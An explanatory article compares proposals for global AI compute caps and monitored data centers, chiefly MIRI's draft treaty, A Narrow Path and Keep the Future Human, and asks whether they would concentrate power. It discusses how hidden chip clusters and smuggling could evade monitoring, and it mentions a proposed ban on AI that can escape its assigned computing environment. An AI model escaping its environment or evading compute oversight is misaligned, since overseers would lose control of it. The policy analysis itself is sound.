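# Global compute caps and monitored data centers: would they concentrate power or spread it?

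## What is a global compute cap, and what would count as concentrating power?

A global compute cap is a legal limit, the same in every country, on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence model. Its advocates want one because several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, and nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, so advocates propose limiting computation, which inspectors can count beforehand. Most also want monitored data centers, where inspectors or devices check what the chips are doing. Four detailed plans of this kind appeared between October 2024 and July 2026, but no government has adopted any of them.

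### Why the plans target computation

In AI, "compute" means the calculation that goes into training or running a model, and the chips that supply it. The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, much as we measure a journey in kilometres and a car's speed in kilometres per hour.

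Training builds a model by passing enormous amounts of data through a network of billions of adjustable numbers and repeatedly correcting those numbers over weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model for its users. Both take a great deal of hardware. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. A cap on training alone would therefore leave existing models in service, along with the many chips that run them.

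Some arithmetic shows why a large training run needs a building full of chips. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that cost $34,000 at release, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) in a number format common in training. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single H100 working without pause would need more than 600 years for that. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 2,700 of them running perfectly, and more in practice, because chips in a large cluster spend time waiting for one another. Epoch AI estimates the size of many known runs:

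| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 7 |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 |

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but larger ones have probably followed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

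The estimates are rough because Epoch's researchers can calculate a run's size directly only when the developer discloses enough about the model or the hardware. Otherwise they infer it from the model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when they tested it on runs of known size. An inspector who saw only the finished model could easily mistake a run at twice the legal limit for a lawful one, so enforcing a cap requires monitoring the chips.

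Chips can be monitored because so few companies make them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips, and by late 2025 Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. All of them except Huawei rely on one manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC. TSMC depends on three makers of high-bandwidth memory (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) and on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that etch the finest circuits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff wrote one of the four plans, chose to focus on chips because of these bottlenecks. MIRI's *Summary* of the plan says that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Software can be emailed across a border, while large numbers of chips have to be sold and physically shipped.

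One AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, and the largest data centers use as much power as a small city. Epoch AI identifies these sites in satellite images by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses such images and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 170 megawatts and the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips.

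Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote another of the four plans, is optimistic about how complete this picture can get. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, gives a figure of about 99% for the share of relevant compute in large sites that owners could declare. Epoch's analysts are more guarded about what outsiders can see. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, they say that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant capacity. Epoch also notes on its website that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it, or how much.

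Chips can also escape oversight through smuggling. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through the end of 2025 in breach of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute. Beijing had no wish to enforce those controls, so this is a poor guide to how well a treaty it had signed would work. But it does show that having only a few manufacturers is not enough to keep track of where chips end up.

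### Reporting thresholds, caps and confinement

Three different legal tools use compute, and people often argue about one while describing another.

A reporting threshold imposes duties on developers of large training runs without forbidding the runs. For example, the European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on the developer of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By 2025 Epoch had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that threshold.

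A global compute cap bans anyone from training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. In the plans discussed here, the ban also applies to the governments that enforce it. The limit can stay fixed for decades or rise on a schedule. One of the plans would also limit how fast a model may run.

Confinement requires owners to bring any sizeable cluster of chips to a registered site and admit inspectors. This alone would not restrict any training run, since the inspectors might only watch. But a cap without confinement would depend on each party reporting its own compute honestly, so the plans combine the two.

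These policies affect the distribution of power very differently. A reporting threshold gives officials information. A cap takes an option away from everybody, but it restricts the strongest developers most, because weaker ones could not have reached the limit anyway. Confinement puts the hardware where somebody else can switch it off. Export controls, which Washington has applied broadly to advanced AI chips for China since 2022, restrict selected buyers but not what the exporting country can build. Critics who object that a cap is a way for the leader to stay ahead may be thinking of export controls.

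The four plans use these tools in different proportions. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, October 2024) proposes preventing superintelligence for twenty years, with governments licensing large training runs in the meantime. *Keep the Future Human* (the physicist Anthony Aguirre, March 2025) calls for hard caps on both training and operation, with part of the enforcement built into the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the draft MIRI treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, July 2026) presents a year-by-year scenario called Plan A, in which it recommends that the United States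 and China slowly raise a shared cap so that superintelligence arrives around 2040.

### The case on each side

Supporters of a cap expect power to concentrate without one. Scher and colleagues think that a private company, perhaps with government help, would build superintelligence under little public oversight, leaving "perhaps 1-10 individuals" in control of it. Kokotajlo fears that one to three companies could take over nearly all paid work while choosing their AIs' values in secret. Supporters argue that if a binding cap forced the leader to stop at the limit, others could catch up, and no one would gain a large enough advantage to overpower the rest.

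Critics argue that a rule binding every company and state needs an enforcer stronger than any of them. They say that whoever sets the ceiling, reads the inspection reports and approves the sanctions would have an authority over a general-purpose technology that no body holds today. Readers of Plan A told Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of its text, that it amounted to an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, comparing the proposed rules to the registration and inspection that American drug factories and pharmacies already accept. Scher and colleagues concede more, writing that centralized infrastructure, monitored training runs and the tracking of researchers could all enable authoritarian abuse, but they defend the treaty because they think the present course carries far greater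 risk.

Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the regime with. Critics compare it with today. Compute is already concentrated, with five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding around 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch's count, but no single body can currently tell all five to stop. Supporters compare the regime with a forecast in which an AI race ends with one winner. If the forecast is right, even a heavy-handed enforcer may leave more people with a say than the race would. If a race would instead leave half a dozen rivals roughly level, the cap creates an enforcer to prevent a monopoly that would not have formed. The case for the cap as a way to spread power therefore depends on a prediction about how AI development would go, and a reader who doubts that prediction can reasonably reject the case while accepting everything MIRI's staff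 say about treaties.

The two sides also measure concentration of power differently. Supporters count how many actors could build an overwhelming AI, while critics count how many give orders about AI. A cap could lower both numbers at once.

### Four questions, asked at three levels

Concentration of power here means that fewer people or bodies decide who may build AI, set its rules, inspect others and use force. That definition yields four questions to put to any plan:

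- Who may build? This covers which companies and states may train the strongest models the rules allow, and how many chips they may have for it.
- Who decides the rules? Somebody must set the ceiling, move it, and grant exceptions for, say, medical research.
- Who may inspect? An inspector learns what others are working on and can often halt it.
- Who may use force? The means run from trade sanctions to cyberattacks and, in the MIRI draft, military strikes as a last resort.

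Plan A could spread AI development more widely while concentrating decisions about it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander says the plan aims for 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries to have about equally good AI. That would be a wider field than today's, though Alexander does not claim to know that the plan would achieve it. Alexander also describes every state other than the United States and China as a "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observer of the regime, so those two would make the decisions even if the plan succeeded. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) argues that how they would decide is unclear, because Plan A gives a great deal of detail on making compute visible but no procedure for settling what to do with it.

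The answers also depend on which relationship one considers: between the leading powers, between those powers and other states, or between a government and its own citizens. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any monitored training run, so each country restrains the other. Other member states can request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but a council that begins with only the United States and China as members decides whether it happens. Officials may interview AI researchers to check that nobody is working on forbidden topics, but the researchers have no matching right to examine what the officials do.

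Dave Friedman makes this point against Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Plan A treats China as a country where power would not concentrate by default, and Friedman answers that this holds only if power means control of the global technological frontier. Inside China, AI could give the Party-state still more power even if Beijing and Washington stayed level. Friedman sees a similar gap on the American side. Private firms own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls the money and the laws, and courts rule on property and constitutional claims, so "the United States decides" is incomplete until we know whether a president could act without them.

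## What would MIRI's draft treaty forbid, and who would run it?

MIRI's draft treaty would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI worldwide, for decades if necessary, with the United States and China jointly in charge. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Scher and colleagues, who drafted it, present it as an example for negotiators to work from and describe its numerical limits as their best guesses.

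Every member state would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from building it. The agreement defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so Article II uses the number of arithmetic operations in training as a practical test. If a developer exceeds the training limits without authorization, member states are to assume that it is trying to build superintelligence. This assumption matters for the rules on force.

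### Who may build

The limits depend on a training run's total FLOP:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without reporting it.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, obtain approval and accept monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.

The agreement sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. Post-training normally means the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product, but the agreement also counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. OpenAI could therefore continue to offer an old model and adjust it within that limit.

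DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the ceiling. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both were near the frontier in 2025 but were not among the largest models. A training run at the ceiling would cost only around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

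The draft is this cautious because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need. Companies can predict how a bigger training run will reduce a model's errors in predicting text, but they cannot reliably forecast from that when a model could, say, do AI research by itself. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both keep improving. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. Its staff admit that their own limit is also a gamble, since they cannot show that 10²⁴ FLOP would be too little to build superintelligence.

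Under a million-dollar ceiling, far more organizations could afford the largest lawful training run than can afford a frontier run today. But Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the agreement leaves these in use. Some are open-weight models that anyone can download. The others would stay with their owners, who could keep selling access while no competitor could lawfully train a new model on the same scale. The companies with the strongest models when the halt began would probably keep that advantage until it ended.

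For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit all its training code, estimate the total FLOP and give officials supervised access to its data. The American and Chinese inspectors must be on site, and both must approve the run in writing, whatever country the laboratory is in. Either can demand changes. They also check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, officials can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if its abilities worry them.

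Officials could also authorize runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes they judge safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety testing. The United States and China could each veto such an exemption.

### What sixteen chips could do

The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without inspection. That many chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Any larger cluster is a "covered chip cluster" and would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips in separate places would count as one cluster if fast links connect them or if they are used for the same job, so nobody could lawfully avoid monitoring by splitting a big cluster among several sites.

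Suppose a laboratory owns exactly 16 H100s. Each performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the laboratory manages to use half of that capacity:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

At that rate it reaches 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years. Matching DeepSeek-R1's training compute would take nearly 16 years.

Scher and colleagues calculate times half as long, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that the laboratory trains with 8-bit numbers. An H100 handles these twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers in the calculation above. The agreement counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so this laboratory would also reach the legal limits twice as fast.

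An uninspected laboratory could therefore pass the reporting threshold within a week or two. Failing to report the run would break the rules, which apply wherever a run takes place, but no inspector would be there to see it. A run past 10²⁴ FLOP would take years of continuous computing, and MIRI hopes someone might notice in that time.

Bigger hidden clusters would need much less time. Scher and colleagues worked out the figures for a range of sizes, together with a target date for putting clusters of each size on an official register:

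| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | On the register by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips are the biggest problem for enforcement. A hidden cluster of 100 could finish a forbidden run in four months. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. MIRI concedes that governments probably cannot monitor 16-chip clusters reliably. The draft also gives inconsistent deadlines. Article V gives each state 120 days to find, register and consolidate every covered cluster, while an appendix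 allows two years for the smallest.

### Where the chips would go

Owners would keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, but with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Governments could offer to buy the chips or subsidize the electricity. Each state would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction, because somebody might repair them.

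Inspectors would then have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. One method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates, while chips that answer users' questions exchange little data, so slow connections obstruct large-scale training and leave inference mostly unaffected. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work and compare the results. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the plan, said this research was at an early stage.

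If officials could not verify what a site was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off. The agreement also allows for devices inside chips that would let the United States and China jointly disable them remotely. Foreign inspectors could get less physical access to military and intelligence sites. Scher and colleagues included this exception to make the agreement easier to accept, though they worry that other states would find it unfair.

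Officials would track new chips from the factory to the data center, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher estimated that about three factories in the world make all the main processors for these chips. Member states could normally buy chips from one another. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, and states outside the agreement could expect to be refused both chips and machines. The two countries could also limit the world's yearly output of AI chips, so that no state could stockpile enough to race for superintelligence after leaving the agreement.

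### Restricted research

The agreement restricts research as well, because better algorithms would let developers build stronger models without exceeding the FLOP limit. The restrictions cover four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to build;
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the FLOP limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
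- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Officials would classify restricted research as either controlled, which researchers could pursue under monitoring, or banned. Nobody in a member state could lawfully fund, host, teach or publish banned research, and each government would set its own penalties. Every member state would have a representative in the division that draws these boundaries, although the United States or China could veto the result.

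American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors inside organizations that used to do frontier research. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. But in the earlier talk, Scher called verification of the research ban a weak point of the plan and the list of methods "a kitchen sink approach".

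These checks also assume that people do the research. If AI systems could do it, inspectors would have to work out whether anyone was using a permitted model to invent better training methods, which Scher considers a much harder problem. When Scher and colleagues drafted the agreement in 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Much stronger models have since come into use, so by their reasoning a treaty signed now would need tighter control of inference than their draft.

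### Who decides the rules

The Executive Council, made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, so either country could block any decision. The council would set policy and would adopt and fund the budget. It could invite other states of its choice into its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they would have no vote. Scher and colleagues leave open which other states might join later. In a May 2026 summary of the plan, MIRI wrote that the council would consist of the United States and China initially "and perhaps ultimately".

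The Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, with divisions including chip tracking, chip use and research controls. The council could appoint and recall its head, the Director-General, who would serve a four-year term, renewable once. The technical body would maintain the list of permitted techniques and propose changes to the limits. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

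The Director-General could immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Because the Director-General would have to justify the change by the danger of waiting, this power would mostly serve to tighten the rules. It would be a weak check on the two governments, because either could veto the change and together they could dismiss the Director-General.

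The council could amend the agreement itself by consensus, and amendments would then take effect for all members. Other members could suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. All members could attend a review conference every three years.

The disputed status of Taiwan, the home of TSMC, would complicate its membership. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, without signing the agreement, declare itself bound by it, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would then open its factories to inspection under rules it had no vote on.

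Under the consensus rule, neither the United States nor China could raise the ceiling for its own companies or drop a restriction that the other considered essential. But if both wanted to raise the ceiling or grant a large exemption to their own projects, no other member could stop them under the draft treaty.

### Who may inspect

The United States and China would each run an independent verification program, using their own intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned, unfiltered. No other state would have a right to that unfiltered information.

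A member could ask the council for a short-notice visit to a site in another state, called a challenge inspection. If the council approved, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours to inspectors acceptable to both states. No state would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. But approval would require consensus, so on a literal reading the United States could veto an inspection in Nevada and China could veto one in Xinjiang. The other country would then have to rely on its own satellites, signals intelligence and informants, which the host would have promised not to obstruct.

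Under the draft treaty, anyone could report a hidden data center or a forbidden training run through a confidential channel, and member states would have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. A state that punished a whistleblower would violate the agreement. This is one of the few provisions that would give an ordinary person some leverage over a government.

### Who may use force

If the council found that a state had broken the agreement, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include seizing chips, sabotaging AI development with cyberattacks, and launching military strikes on AI hardware.

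Article XII lets any member act on its own, without the council's permission, if it has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The target can be a member or a state that never joined. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies it must come after milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for regime change. Members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions.

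The presumption in Article II broadens this. If a government let a company repeat the DeepSeek-R1 training run, which was four times the limit, other members would be entitled to assume that the company was trying to build superintelligence. The main remaining legal protection against a strike would be the requirement that force be necessary and proportionate.

The right to use force is formally the most widely distributed power in the agreement, since Portugal would hold it on the same terms as China, but few states have the means to sabotage or bomb a foreign data center. The council would review each action afterwards and could penalize a state that had acted without good cause. If that judgment also required consensus, as the voting rule implies, the United States and China could each block one against itself.

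Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think deterrence is central to the plan and works better when everyone knows the consequences. They also argue that written conditions make abuse harder than an unwritten understanding would.

A state could withdraw from the treaty with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to surrender or disable its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence. The authors concede that such barriers can fail, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building nuclear weapons. They left out stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

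### How the earlier draft shared out the votes

This arrangement replaced a more conventional one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accompanied the September 2025 book of that name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same FLOP limits, the same 16-chip line and nearly the same article on force. The main difference is in who would run the system:

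| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main authority | International Superintelligence Agency | Executive Council, assisted by a technical body |
| Council seats | 15: the five permanent Security Council members and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Council votes | Majority, with two-thirds for some decisions | Consensus |
| Role of other members | One vote each in a yearly conference that sets policy | Advice and a review conference every three years |
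| Approval of monitored runs | By the agency, with 30 days' silence counting as approval | In writing, by American and Chinese inspectors |
| Who sees reports on lawful runs | The agency | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Amendments | No member may object | Council consensus |

Under the September draft, the United States and China would have needed six more votes at a full council meeting to change the limits, and eight more to exempt a project of their own. A majority could also have sent inspectors to an American or Chinese site even if the host objected. These rules would have spread authority, although five states would have kept permanent seats.

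Scher and colleagues argue for the narrower council because decision-making should reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities", since no agreement can work without the United States and China, and because an agreement that needs few votes to change can adapt faster. They also doubt that either power would trust an international agency to do all the checking. These arguments concern what the two powers would sign and how well the system would work, so they give smaller states little reason to prefer the November text.

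The November version also narrowed the restrictions on research. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft covered any improvement in the efficiency of frontier AI and all AI research outside machine learning. The November version covers advances that are significant steps toward superintelligence, and it explicitly protects work on particular applications. It also dropped a provision for monitoring researchers' whereabouts, though officials could still track their employment.

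### How the halt would start and end

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once, so they sketch a hypothetical series of stages. The United States and China would first declare that neither will be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and would begin tracking chips within their borders. Next they would open secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other before major training runs. Other states could start making voluntary disclosures at this point, using the arrangements between the two countries as a template. The United States and China would then lead negotiations on binding limits and test the verification methods together. The full agreement would take effect only after that.

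The order favors the two founders, the United States and China, because they would settle the reporting formats and much of the inspection system before most states joined the negotiations. It would also give both governments time to learn whether verification works before either one stopped its own companies.

The agreement would last indefinitely, and it contains no test that would end the ban automatically. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that leaders might set for lifting it. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), and experts would have to agree that the methods would work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls against misuse, and there would have to be a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Leaders might also add requirements on unemployment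 or the concentration of power.

None of these conditions appears in the fifteen articles, so ending the halt would be a political decision by the council. If alignment researchers declared the problem solved and only Washington believed them, the halt would continue. The paper also does not specify who would own or direct the global project. That is a large omission for anyone worried about concentrated power, because the project might build the technology that the agreement had kept from everyone else.

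### What the authors concede

Besides the risk of authoritarian abuse, Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Inspections could leak sensitive information. They also call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". They accept these drawbacks because they think racing toward superintelligence carries a serious chance of human extinction.

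Scher and colleagues are less sure that the agreement would hold. A state could hide a project or refuse to join, and leaders who suspected a secret effort elsewhere might abandon the agreement and try to build superintelligence first. Keeping existing chips running adds to this danger. If governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the hardware in place so that people could keep using existing AI, and they acknowledge that this could let a defecting state move quickly.

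## What limits do A Narrow Path and Keep the Future Human propose?

In 2023 Andrea Miotti, the founder and director of the nonprofit ControlAI, co-wrote a short draft treaty that would have banned AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling MIRI later proposed. Miotti was later the lead author of *A Narrow Path*, which begins with national licensing and ends with a single international developer. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would set the ceiling a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and rely heavily on controls built into the chips.

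### The 2023 draft and its exempt laboratory

The draft treaty had two thresholds. Member states would have prohibited the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, including military ones. Read literally, this would have made it illegal to use GPT-4, whereas MIRI's agreement leaves existing models in service. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have had to show that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The lower threshold would have brought many university projects under regulation, since a single H100 can do 10²¹ operations in about twelve days.

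The treaty would have given no state a special seat. It would have entered into force soon after any two states ratified it, and all members would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. Members would have declared their large concentrations of chips and reported suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council. The draft had no counterpart to MIRI's article on military force. It left the creation of its main enforcer, an international agency, to later negotiations. The agency would have adjusted both thresholds, and it could have lifted the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

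The agency would also have studied very powerful AI systems to learn how to control them. Two papers from the same year expanded this into a much bolder proposal, the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.) *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a single secure facility where leading researchers from around the world would try to design powerful, safe AI. Nobody else could lawfully train a model above the compute cap. *Taking control* (2023) presents the treaty as a step toward such an organization and proposes that MAGIC also set the cap and update it as algorithms improve.

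The treaty never mentions an exempt laboratory, and one reader objected strongly to adding one. The case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, which is as true of an international consortium as of OpenAI or the American military. The reader argued that if the cap is low enough to exceed harmlessly, governments will want to exceed it for their own projects, and if it is high enough that exceeding it is dangerous, then it is also dangerous for MAGIC, the exempt laboratory, to exceed it. The reader also thought that people could accept a rule with no exceptions, but would not accept being told that a more responsible group will build what they may not.

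Supporters of an exemption reply that without the research, the world might never learn how to control advanced AI, and the ban could never safely end. A laboratory with no competitors could also stop whenever an experiment looked worrying, which is hard for a company in a race. This addresses the danger of haste well, but a careful laboratory could still make a mistake. It is also unclear how much of the research needs models above the cap. MIRI's case-by-case exemptions are a middle course, since no laboratory would have a standing right to exceed the cap.

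MAGIC's exemption from the cap affects who may build more than any other clause in these plans. A cap alone would stop everyone at the same line, but the exemption would let MAGIC continue past it and gain a lead no one else could have. MAGIC would also decide where everyone else must stop. Many countries might share control of MAGIC and so hold that lead jointly, but its voting rules would then matter a great deal.

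It is hard to restrain AI development without concentrating power. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats this as a central worry about many forms of international restraint, especially those designed to let safety research continue and development resume when it is safe. A permanent ban with no exceptions would avoid the problem, but few advocates of a cap want one.

Other proposals keep a single developer but try to weaken its control. In *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, an international organization would gather most frontier compute into a few secure sites, and participating states would keep their own means of halting its work, from shared off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. That would protect states from the developer if they could tell what it was doing and were willing to act.

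### Twenty years of licenses and bans

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. In Phase 0, called Safety, countries would immediately adopt laws and create institutions intended to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, would add international institutions so that these controls survive rivalry between states and attempts by rogue developers to evade them. In Phase 2, researchers would work toward transformative AI that people can control.

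The first phase relies on national regulators. As *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) summarizes it, the plan combines licenses based on compute, bans on dangerous capabilities, and a duty on developers to justify the safety of their systems. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief addressed to governments in general, gives figures for a national system along these lines. There would be three kinds of license:

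- A training license, for anyone who wants to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The applicant must present plans for reducing risks and for shutting the system down.
- A compute license, for data centers and cloud providers with more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. They must track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An application license, for anyone building on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the changes made the model significantly more capable.

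The second figure corresponds to about 100 H100s, six times the largest cluster that MIRI would leave uninspected. A data center just below the limit, running every chip at full speed, would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The two thresholds therefore fit together reasonably well, since an unlicensed site would struggle to complete a training run that needed a license.

Neither figure is a cap, because a company could train above 10²⁵ FLOP if the regulator agreed. What would stop it from going too far is a set of four bans, which apply to models of any size:

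- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks;
- AI for which nobody can make a robust argument that it won't use dangerous capabilities;
- AI that can escape from its assigned computing environment;
- AI that improves or develops other AI.

An inspector can count arithmetic operations, but somebody has to judge whether a model violates one of these bans. Readers of *A Narrow Path* argued especially about the last one. One thought its drawbacks outweighed what it would achieve. Miotti's team answered that it covers only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimization rather than written as code by a person. Another reader pointed out that this describes nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT. Developers now routinely use a large model to produce training data for a smaller one, and the ban, read literally, would cover that too.

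The regulator would have broad discretion and strong powers. Under the ControlAI brief, it could revoke licenses, delete AI systems and pursue criminal cases. An AI Safety Board would define the thresholds and could order the shutdown of any model or application, with advice from a group of scientists. Under the full plan, regulators could also have whole teams dismissed and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. Miotti and colleagues want these regulators to be independent of politicians, which would be hard to arrange in China. A regulator that politicians controlled could use the same powers to decide which companies survive.

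Phase 1 again includes an exempt laboratory, an international research project called GUARD. Aguirre writes that the plan "funnels all frontier AI development through a single international entity", with powerful global bodies supervising it. Several licensed companies might work at the frontier during Phase 0, but one international body would later replace them.

The plan initially gives Washington and Beijing less explicit control than MIRI's agreement does, since each country would run its own licensing system. It also gives each of them less assurance about the other during those years, because national regulation depends on both governments being strict with their own companies.

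### A higher cap, with controls in the chips

Aguirre endorses Miotti's plan but thinks it needs more political will and coordination than the proposal in *Keep the Future Human*, which aims to prevent superintelligence and to make human-level AGI very difficult to build lawfully. It has two hard limits:

- 10²⁷ FLOP for all the computation that goes into an AI system's output, including training;
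- 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the rate at which a system may run.

The first limit in Keep the Future Human was larger than any training run when the essay appeared in March 2025. It is about 48 times GPT-4's training compute and twice Grok 4's. Aguirre intended it to sit above existing models, but if training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the leading companies' largest runs have now passed the limit, and it would block them today.

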